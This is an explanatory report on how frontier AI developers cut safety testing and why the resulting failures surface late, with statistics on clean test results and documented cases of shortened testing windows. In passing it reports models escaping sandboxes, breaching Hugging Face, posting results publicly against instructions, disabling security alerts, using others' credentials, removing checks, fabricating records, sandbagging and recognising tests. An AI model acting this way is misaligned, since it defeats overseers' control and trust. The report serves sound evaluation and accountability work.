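# Safety shortcuts by AI developers and why their failures are found late

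## What is a safety shortcut, and where in AI development can one be taken?

An AI developer takes a safety shortcut when, to save money or time, it drops, shortens, narrows or postpones safety work it would otherwise have done. This matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, noted in November 2026 that much of the safety testing of these models still happens inside the companies that build them. Often, therefore, only a company's staff know whether a given test ran in full, ran briefly or never ran.

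A company can save money, time and computing power by skipping some safety work. When OpenAI extended its monitoring of models in August 2026, it estimated that this would take extra computing power equal to 20% of what the monitored models use to run, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Tighter security for its research systems also brought significant costs and delays. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

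### The steps from training to use

A developer trains a model on a very large body of text and other data, then refines it, in large part by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Because cheating can also score well, engineers and safety researchers check the tasks for loopholes, run the model in a sandbox (a computing environment closed off from other systems) and monitor its actions. OpenAI proposed guidelines for this stage in September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they include manual review of training data, tamper-proof records of what the model did, live monitoring that can pause a run and alert a person on call, and having checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) attack the sandbox. OpenAI expects the list to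 change, so a training run that lacks one item is not deficient for that reason alone. But a team in a hurry can cut back on any of these measures, for example by checking only a sample of the data or starting the run before the monitoring works.

Next is internal deployment, when the company's own staff use the model for research, coding or testing. Some models never go further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches customers. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that staff can connect an internal model to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also covers a review before internal deployment and the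 monitoring of internal use.

The shortcut at this step is to give staff the model before the review is finished or monitoring is running. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because the companies promise less public reporting on internal models. Anthropic's commitments are in its safety framework, a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it must do when a model crosses a threshold. Version 3.0 of that framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic has since amended, requires a risk report to cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. That includes, at a minimum, any model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

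Evaluation and red-teaming begin during training and continue until release. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the model fail, for instance through role-play or repeated questioning. In-house teams do most of this work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a first round of automated tests, followed where needed by expert red-teaming and by third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims. Under the framework, OpenAI "may" seek this outside input. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 the company named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors.

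Most of the familiar kinds of shortcut are taken at this step. The simplest is to shorten the test window, the time testers have with a model before the decision to release it. In 2024, unnamed sources alleged that OpenAI's safety team had less than a week to test GPT-4o, while the company said that it "didn't cut corners" (Windows Central, *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*).

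Cutting staff or computing power weakens a test less visibly, because a test reveals only the abilities that testers manage to draw out of the model, a process called elicitation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists possible methods, such as more computing power per answer, tools, further training of the model, and better prompts. The number of attempts also matters. If a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten, a test that allows a single attempt will miss the ability 90% of the time, while five independent attempts have a 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, chance of at least one success. A test with fewer attempts therefore tends to yield a lower score, which makes the model look safer. OpenAI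 accordingly treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Testers can also cover fewer risks, or cover them only in their easiest form. Anthropic pointed out in November 2026 that a model may refuse a harmful request at first but comply after several follow-up questions, so a developer that tests only single prompts will miss this. Testers can also work on an earlier checkpoint while training continues, which saves time but means the model they test differs somewhat from the one customers get.

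The developer then compares the results with the thresholds in its safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that such frameworks usually also specify when evaluations must happen and when development should stop. OpenAI sorts cyber risk into three tiers. A model reaches the second if, for example, it can automate an attack from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets, and the third if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. The final determination is a holistic judgement, which leaves the company room to reach a convenient conclusion. A company can also rewrite the threshold, or the safeguards that go with it, so that a model which would have needed more protection no longer does. Revisions are common and usually come with a reason. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic revised its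 threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match more closely the threat it had in mind. A revision looks suspicious mainly when it comes just as a model is about to cross the old threshold.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one document on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its leadership can approve or reject such recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, under version 3.0 of its policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, are normally told afterwards. In both companies, the people responsible for the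 launch date also make the final judgment on the evidence. They can take a shortcut without changing any tests, by deciding before the results are in or by accepting a weaker argument than they accepted last time. They can also wait, as OpenAI did when it held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra.

When developers release a model, they also publish a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The European code also requires them to send regulators a model report before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Anthropic adds a risk report every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this report goes beyond a system card by assessing the overall level of risk and giving the company's reasons for going ahead. If a report is late or lacks detail, the public loses its main way of finding out what the testers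 did, though the model itself is no worse.

Developers continue to monitor a model after release. OpenAI relies on automated classifiers, human review and investigations, and also learns of incidents from users, employees, regulators and the press. Teams can take shortcuts here by reviewing fewer of the conversations that classifiers flag, or by launching a feature before its monitoring is ready.

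### Telling a shortcut from other things

A developer takes a safety shortcut when it leaves out safety work that it would have done without a deadline or the cost. What it would have done is best judged against a baseline the company set itself, such as its written policy, its test plan for the model or its practice at the previous release, because a company with unlimited time and money could go on testing forever. If a team planned four weeks of red-teaming but did only one because the launch date was fixed, it took a shortcut. Doing one week would not be a shortcut if that was the original plan, even a poor one, unless the launch date had already shaped the plan.

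Some reductions in safety work are real gains in efficiency. Anthropic used to depend heavily on bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding ways around a model's safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of developing an internal method at least as good as all the bounty participants together, for safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company declared the goal met in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. If the company now ran fewer bounties for those safeguards, it would have the comparison as evidence that it lost nothing. However, Anthropic made the comparison itself, and only for one type of safeguard.

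Honest mistakes also differ from safety shortcuts. In September 2026 a research model at OpenAI reached the live internet during training because of a wrong setting in DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days. An error like this involves a shortcut only if someone decided to skip the check that would have caught it.

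Some risks are ones that nobody yet knew how to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped at the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying to get past them, and the company's existing evaluations had not captured the behaviour. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. This fits the description of an unknown risk fairly well, though a critic could reply that a company building a model for long tasks might have thought to test it on long tasks first. Nothing OpenAI has published settles whether anyone proposed doing so and was overruled.

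One of the better documented cases is hard to classify. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. The company said the delay had allowed better tests and judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The delay looks like the opposite of a shortcut, but the missing techniques could be the result of oversight or haste. The longer interval means fewer tests, though each may be more thorough, and whether readers see it as a shortcut will depend largely on how much they trust the company's explanation.

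Outsiders can seldom do better than this, because the answer to the counterfactual question is in schedules, drafts and staff conversations. Even OpenAI's new assessors, who may see checkpoints, source code and training data, have no access to the company's internal Slack. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who are not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. For now, the assessors can more easily learn which tests the company ran than why it left others out.

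### Latent failure and detection lag

A shortcut rarely causes harm at once. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, a study of industrial accidents, the psychologist James Reason (1990) distinguished active failures, errors with an immediate bad effect, from latent failures, decisions whose damage can lie dormant until a local event triggers it. In the Zeebrugge ferry disaster of 1987, the active failure was leaving harbour with the bow doors open. The latent failures behind it were an overworked, undermanned crew and strong pressure from management to keep to the schedule. Reason also cited an analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear power plants, which traced only about 8% of the root causes to the operators. These figures are old and come from a different industry, and Reason called the underlying metaphor, of germs resident in a body,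 "far from being a workable theory".

The distinction still applies to AI. A latent failure is a fault that exists in a system but has not yet caused visible harm. For example, a model that gives dangerous instructions after the fifth follow-up question has this fault on the day of release, even if no one has asked that many questions yet.

Detection lag is the time between a lapse in safety work and the recognition of the failure it let through. Full recognition includes knowing which lapse was responsible, so the lag has four stretches:

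1. From the lapse to first exposure, when the model first runs in a setting where the fault could do damage.
2. From exposure to first harm. This depends on a trigger and can take hours or years.
3. From harm to recognition, when someone sees that the harm happened and that the model's behaviour was a failure.
4. From recognition to a traced cause, when investigators connect the failure to the work that was missing.

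A count of incidents is a lagging indicator because it stays at zero until the third stretch is over. Good monitoring can bring recognition before harm. After the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, OpenAI replayed its models' recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the alarm came about 30 minutes after the models left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was a fairly easy test, because the incident was already known and the safeguards were built after it. The DNS case in September is stronger evidence because it was live. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

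Exposure can begin well before release. OpenAI's long-running model was instructed to post its benchmark results only to Slack. During an internal evaluation, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results to a public GitHub page, where other participants picked them up. The models that broke into Hugging Face were also internal versions, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out. Measuring the lag from the release date starts too late in cases like these, and is impossible for a model that the company never releases.

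## Why can a poorly tested model look as safe as a well tested one?

Testers can report only the faults they find. Many faults are rare, so testers who run fewer tests are more likely to find none. They then report "no failures", just as they might after a much larger test of a much safer model.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations and testers run n of them. The chance that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the highest plausible failure rate after a clean result to be the p at which such a result would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is known as the rule of three, and it puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n conversations without a failure. The 95% means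 that if the true rate were above the bound, at least 95% of tests of that size would turn up a failure.

If a fault occurs in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 37% chance of missing it, and a test of 1,000 has about a 90% chance. The same model is therefore more likely to look safe in the smaller test. Testers would need roughly 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If customers hold 10 million conversations a day with the model, the fault occurs about 1,000 times a day.

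| Conversations tested | Chance of missing the 1-in-10,000 fault | Upper bound on the failure rate after a clean result | Failures a day at that bound, with 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.01% | 1,000 |

A small test is misleading mainly when the developer publishes the score without the upper bound on the failure rate. "No failures, and a rate of at most 0.3%" is a weaker claim than "no failures, and a rate of at most 0.03%". In November 2026 Anthropic published recommendations on how to design, run and report safety tests. Its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company asks developers to report statistical uncertainty,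 so that readers can tell a real improvement from noise, and to document how they set up a test, so that others can repeat it.

Even a test that follows careful guidance can leave considerable uncertainty about a model's failure rate. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for outside researchers applying for grants, suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple, single-question tests and at least 100 for complex tests with several turns of conversation. If a model passed every item in a test of the minimum size, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% for the simple test and 3% for the complex one. Those sizes are reasonable for comparing how often models handle a delicate conversation badly, but far too small to rule out a rare failure with severe consequences.

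### When the 3/n rule breaks down

The rule assumes that the conversations are independent, that they resemble real use and that the grader detects every failure. None of these assumptions is exactly true.

Test results are not independent when the questions are near-copies. If a team writes 100 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times, it has 10,000 conversations, but they reveal little more than 100 would about a fault that depends on the scenario.

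Repeated testing can also make a faulty model look safe. The system card for Claude 4 describes running the same tests on many checkpoints and using the results to guide training. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist inferred from this an unstated rule, which was to continue until a checkpoint passed enough tests and then release it. If Anthropic did follow such a rule, the released model would be certain to have passed, whatever its faults. Suppose four checkpoints all have the one-in-10,000 fault, and a developer runs a fresh test of 10,000 conversations on each. The chance that at least one test misses the fault is 1 − 0.63⁴, or about 84%, compared with 37% for a single checkpoint.

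Test conversations can also differ from real ones. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, added that results become less reliable as testers move from a model alone to a system built around it, and then to several AI agents working together. But safety tests usually contain far more dangerous requests than ordinary traffic does, so a clean run may justify more confidence about ordinary users than 3/n suggests. It justifies less confidence about a determined attacker, who keeps changing the request until something works.

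Graders also miss failures. If a grader overlooks half of them, a clean run of 10,000 conversations is only as much evidence of safety as a perfectly graded clean run of 5,000. Developers increasingly use AI models as graders because people cannot read that many transcripts. Business Standard gives an example from Anthropic's recommendations, in which an AI grader rates a response as safe because it contains a warning, even though it also contains harmful information. Anthropic therefore recommends checking AI graders against human experts. This check takes experts' time, and a developer that skips it may well get better scores.

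### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

Testers can learn more from each question than whether the model passes or fails. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a test typically contains hundreds to thousands of questions, while models in use handle billions a day. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question might draw 199 refusals and one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance of the harmful answer the question's elicitation probability, in this case 0.5%. The model will almost certainly pass if testers ask the question once, but asking it many times gives them an early warning.

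Much of the risk comes from the few questions with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the highest probability is likely to rise as people ask more questions. To estimate how much it rises, the researchers first convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which increases with p. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score increases. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test, then extend it to estimate the highest probability among, say, 90,000 questions.

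To check the method, the researchers generated requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 questions and compared them with results on 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast of the worst question's probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Misuse forecasts that went from 900 questions to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give a developer false confidence.

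These are good results for so little data, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. A developer that expects 100 failures a day could get 1,000 and still count the forecast as accurate by this standard. Because the line is based on only ten points, an unusual test set can skew it. The method also assumes that real questions follow the same distribution as the test questions and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, which are now old.

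A forecast of this kind estimates how likely a failure is, but testers also need examples of the failure to study. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing realistic examples of a rare behaviour, which are transcripts the model might have written itself. None of the earlier training methods beat the simple baseline of sampling answers from the model until some show the behaviour, then training the model further on those. If a behaviour appears once in 10,000 answers, finding each starting example takes about 10,000 answers, so developers still need to run a large search, at least at the start.

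### The same problem with time

Shortening the test period has a similar effect to cutting the number of conversations. Suppose a fault takes two months of testing to find on average, and testers have the same chance of finding it each day they look. The chance that they have found it after t months is then 1 − e^(−t/2), which is about 11% after one week, 63% after two months and 95% after six months. The two-month average is invented, but it is plausible, since GPT-4's testers reportedly found some of its dangerous capabilities only after that long.

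In practice, the chance of finding a fault changes from day to day. Testers find the easy faults early, which makes later weeks less productive, but they also learn a model's weak points and build better tools. Several teams working at once can make up for some of the lost time if they have enough access to the model. Outside testers often lack that access. They may have to share a single connection and soon reach its usage limit, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

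Before letting staff use its model Claude Mythos Preview in tools where it can act on its own, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing the model's alignment, which is how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend. A team ran about 12 assessments in parallel and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. But according to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the model's system card, the most concerning behaviours emerged only later, in monitored internal use. The 24-hour window was a new step that Anthropic plans to improve, so it was not a safety shortcut. It is also unclear whether another week of testing would have helped, because staff may have put the model in situations that no tester had thought of.

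### Faults that more of the same testing will miss

A larger sample helps only if the fault could appear in it. Otherwise, a million clean conversations give a very precise failure rate for that kind of conversation but don't show whether the model has the fault.

A poorly tested model can look as safe as a well tested one, most obviously when nobody has written a test for the property in question. Most published safety benchmarks cover only risks that someone has already defined, such as toxic language or a fixed list of prompts for getting round safeguards. Developers' own tests have a similar bias. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company often builds a test after it identifies a type of failure, so its tests partly reflect failures it did not foresee. For instance, it had no test for flattery when it approved the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Testers are also unlikely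 to anticipate some failures, such as when a user told an OpenAI agent not to send Slack messages and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them as well.

OpenAI partly addresses this by having AI agents look for failures that its fixed tests do not cover. These auditor agents can change a task, see how the model reacts and then try something else. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them, and making up records to replace lost data without telling the user. OpenAI checks the findings and turns some into permanent tests. This seems a sensible use of computing power, but a developer under pressure could easily cut it, because an open-ended search is never obviously complete.

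Sometimes a test measures the wrong thing. Anthropic's example is a test that counts how often a model refuses to talk about suicide. A model that refuses every such question gets a perfect score while giving no help to someone in crisis. Anthropic recommends that developers define what they want to measure before they start, with help from psychologists, biologists or other experts on the risk. It also wants tests to count both harmful answers and needless refusals, because a developer can improve either number by letting the other get worse.

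Safety precautions can also leave gaps in testing. After some incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many of the tests that give models internet access, and added live monitoring to the tests that still need that access. The decision was probably right, but the company will know less about what its models do online until it resumes or replaces the paused tests.

#### Weak effort to draw out an ability

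If testers use poor prompts or too few tools, extra attempts will only make the same low score more precise. Anthropic had this problem when it tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could time rare harmful actions to best strategic effect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the test drew out so little of the model's ability that Anthropic had less confidence in the result, and that the company had no alternative test. Mowshowitz would assume that future models have the ability, whatever they score. This assumption is cautious, but it means the test can no longer provide reassurance.

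#### Single questions

A developer that tests only single questions, however many, will miss harm that builds up over several follow-ups. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative, and the conversation gradually turns into preparation for a romance scam, though each question looks harmless by itself.

Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to each answer, so that a conversation can take a different course each time. The model under test fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point, so length alone can greatly change the result. A model with a 1% chance of responding inappropriately at each turn would fail a single-question test 1% of the time and a 20-turn test about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰). But long conversations cost more to run and grade, which is presumably one reason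 Anthropic's suggested minimum sample is ten times smaller for them. Developers therefore have to trade realism against sample size, and a hurried developer can save money by reducing both.

#### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when its questions are so easy for leading models that they all score about the same. A careful developer and a careless one can then publish nearly identical scores. Running more questions of the same kind may eventually show a difference between two models, but only on easy cases, not on the hard ones that matter.

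By the time OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in 2025, its recent models did very well on its standard test of whether models avoid producing disallowed content. Even the component that summarises the models' reasoning scored 0.95 out of 1. The company therefore added a second, more difficult set of questions. High scores can also result from training on the benchmark, and Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios that companies may be doing this if everyone scores 95%. Anthropic recommends new and varied questions for this reason.

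Saturation has a different effect on tests of dangerous abilities. If every new model solves all the routine hacking tasks, the test no longer reassures anyone, but developers also can't use it to measure how much further the ability goes. A harder test can cost far more than continuing with the old one. The testing company EquiStamp was asked to build a harder test from serious software flaws that nobody had yet made public. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that buying them would mean bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

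#### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model behaves better as a result, testers will underestimate how often it fails in real use. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test conversations and always behaves well in those. Then only 1,000 out of 10,000 test conversations show how it behaves in real use. About 90% of the time, testers will miss a fault that occurs in one in 10,000 real conversations, just as they would if they had run only 1,000 tests that the model didn't recognise. If the model recognises every test, running more tests will not reveal the fault.

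Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model might also sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either on its own initiative or because a person told it to. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier snapshots from its training by having an AI model grade a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts. The company thinks a model is unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its written reasoning. Mowshowitz doubts that this will remain true, and expects the check to fail when it matters most.

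However, evaluation awareness does not always make a model look better. OpenAI studied models that often reason about the test they are taking and found, somewhat to its surprise, that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The result suggests that what a model thinks a test is for can explain part of the difference. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. OpenAI's account gives no figures for either effect and covers only one kind of behaviour, so it is weak evidence against the simple view that models behave well only when watched.

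Outside reviewers are less comfortable relying on such tests to show that a model is safe. The evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about whether the alignment tests were sensitive enough, given that the model might recognise them. METR also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and concluded that there might be more. Redwood Research argues more broadly that the available evidence does not strongly support claims that testing would have caught a misaligned model. Both Anthropic and METR depend on such claims in their risk assessments. Anthropic itself was only "moderately confident" that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk.

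### Why the saving shows and the loss does not

A developer that cuts a test from 10,000 conversations to 1,000 sees right away that it has saved time and money. It is also less likely to catch a fault, if there is one. For a fault that occurs on average once in 10,000 conversations, the chance of catching it falls from about 63% to about 10%, but the test results don't show this drop.

Suppose, again for illustration, that one new model in ten has this fault, and that the developer holds back any model in which it finds the fault. About 3.7% of its models would reach customers with the fault undetected if it used the larger test, and about 9% if it used the smaller one. Cutting the test therefore lets through one additional faulty model in roughly every 19. For the other 18, the cut doesn't change whether a faulty model reaches customers, and it still saves the developer time and money.

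## What is known about cuts in testing and safety work?

Most of the public evidence of cuts concerns OpenAI. The company may have cut more than its rivals, but more of its former staff have also talked to reporters, and it has disclosed more test dates than most developers. The evidence ranges from system cards and company policies to unconfirmed anonymous accounts, which don't always agree with the documents.

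### Time

The best-known claim is that OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and only days with o3 in 2025. The Financial Times reported this, citing eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said on the record that AI companies are "all in a rush", but he had left OpenAI about a year earlier. An OpenAI spokesperson said descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair", according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

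Three anonymous people told the Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI's safety staff felt pressed to rush new tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks to meet the May 2024 launch date set by the company's leaders. An unnamed representative of the testing team confirmed that the tests took a single week. The representative said this was enough time but admitted that the schedule was "squeezed", and OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. The team had practised for weeks beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with company leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming, so the company could have acted on a bad result without missing its launch date.

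The week covered only part of GPT-4o's testing. The GPT-4o system card says that outside red-teamers used successive versions of the model from early March, about ten weeks before launch, so someone could truthfully report the testing time as either one week or ten. The six-month figure for GPT-4 is also imprecise. The GPT-4 system card says that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before release, but doesn't say how long any of them had access to the model.

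System cards and evaluators' reports sometimes give exact dates for safety testing. The blogger miclchen collected these dates in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model to help and spot-checking the results. The table shows some of the periods given to outside testers.

| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
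| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" by METR's account |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
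| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |

These figures don't show a steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days to three weeks in under a year, then fell to two weeks. METR wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time, which some readers took to mean that its testing time had been cut. According to a correction in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, METR had not meant that it got less time for o3 than for o1. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models did shrink, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

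However, these windows are short by the standard of the European Union's code of practice, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. Only GPT-5 in the table comes close, as METR had access four weeks before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that outside evaluators still get "days rather than weeks", despite some improvement. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix broken ones and run them again. This reduces both false alarms and missed dangers, so developers can benefit too.

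Even two weeks can leave little time for testing the right version. METR published a log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. OpenAI gave METR an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025 and another on November 7. On November 11 it told METR to treat the second one as final. A day later it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. METR still judged the model low-risk, partly because the results fitted earlier trends and partly because of OpenAI's assurances, which METR had not independently checked.

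Apollo Research, one of the testers of Claude Opus 4.6, received its first checkpoint 12 days before the model's launch and had even less time to test it. It decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, making it one of the clearest documented cases of a short testing window preventing an assessment.

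In July 2026, some anonymous testers told Axios that they were getting days to test where they used to get weeks. Axios did not say which companies they meant. The same month, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that "release cycles have come down greatly", according to Gizmodo. He added that the company had bigger coordination problems around safety than ever before. Shorter release cycles don't necessarily mean shorter tests, since a company can test several models at once or test during training, but they leave less room for delay.

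### Scope

Developers can also keep the same schedule and test less. A standard test may understate what a model could do for someone who fine-tunes it, or trains it further, for instance on virology papers. OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering. But it had done so only with older, less capable models, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The safety report for o3-mini fits this account, as it gives a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o on one biological task and none for fine-tuned versions of newer models.

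Two sources support the claim that OpenAI later weakened its promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models: the April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there. Adler said he was "overall happy" with the update but accused OpenAI of quietly dropping the commitment. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that no standard requires such tests and that OpenAI follows best practice and documents what it does. Adler and Heidecke can both be right, because a company can meet the industry's standard and still break its own promise. OpenAI did fine-tune gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, on biology and hacking tasks before releasing it in August 2025.

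The second complaint about scope is that OpenAI tests checkpoints that differ from the model it releases. A former technical employee, whom the Financial Times did not name, called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

Whether testing an earlier version of a model is good enough depends on the property being tested. Anthropic used a version of Claude Opus 4.6 from before the end of training for one expensive test, which checked whether the model hid information in its written reasoning. Anthropic argued that such a habit would develop gradually and that most of the reinforcement learning was already over. That argument is sensible for a habit that develops slowly, but weak for refusals or flattery, which a developer may change on purpose in the last weeks of training.

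Testing several checkpoints can be safer than testing only the last. When testing for dangerous abilities, Anthropic counted the highest score of any version of Opus 4.6, because some earlier versions did better than the final one. Checkpoint testing is a shortcut when it replaces a test of the released model that the developer would otherwise have run. Developers don't always rely on earlier checkpoints. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a second version without its usual safeguards, and access to the models' raw reasoning.

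A developer can also narrow a review by leaving out a tester. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute, according to a Financial Times report covered in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was reportedly the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access, and the institute had tested an earlier version of Mythos in April. Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. It may have been political rather than meant to save time, since some analysts think American companies are becoming more protective of their technology. In that case it would not be a safety shortcut as defined here, although a very experienced team still did not get to review the model before release.

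### Safety reports

Missing safety reports are the easiest cuts to document, because anyone can check whether a company has published one. Four well-known cases date from the spring and summer of 2025:

- **Gemini 2.5 Pro.** Google released the model in March and published a short model card, a brief form of system card, about three weeks later. Obsolete notes that Fortune had reported the delay as a breach of commitments to the White House and at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model internally.
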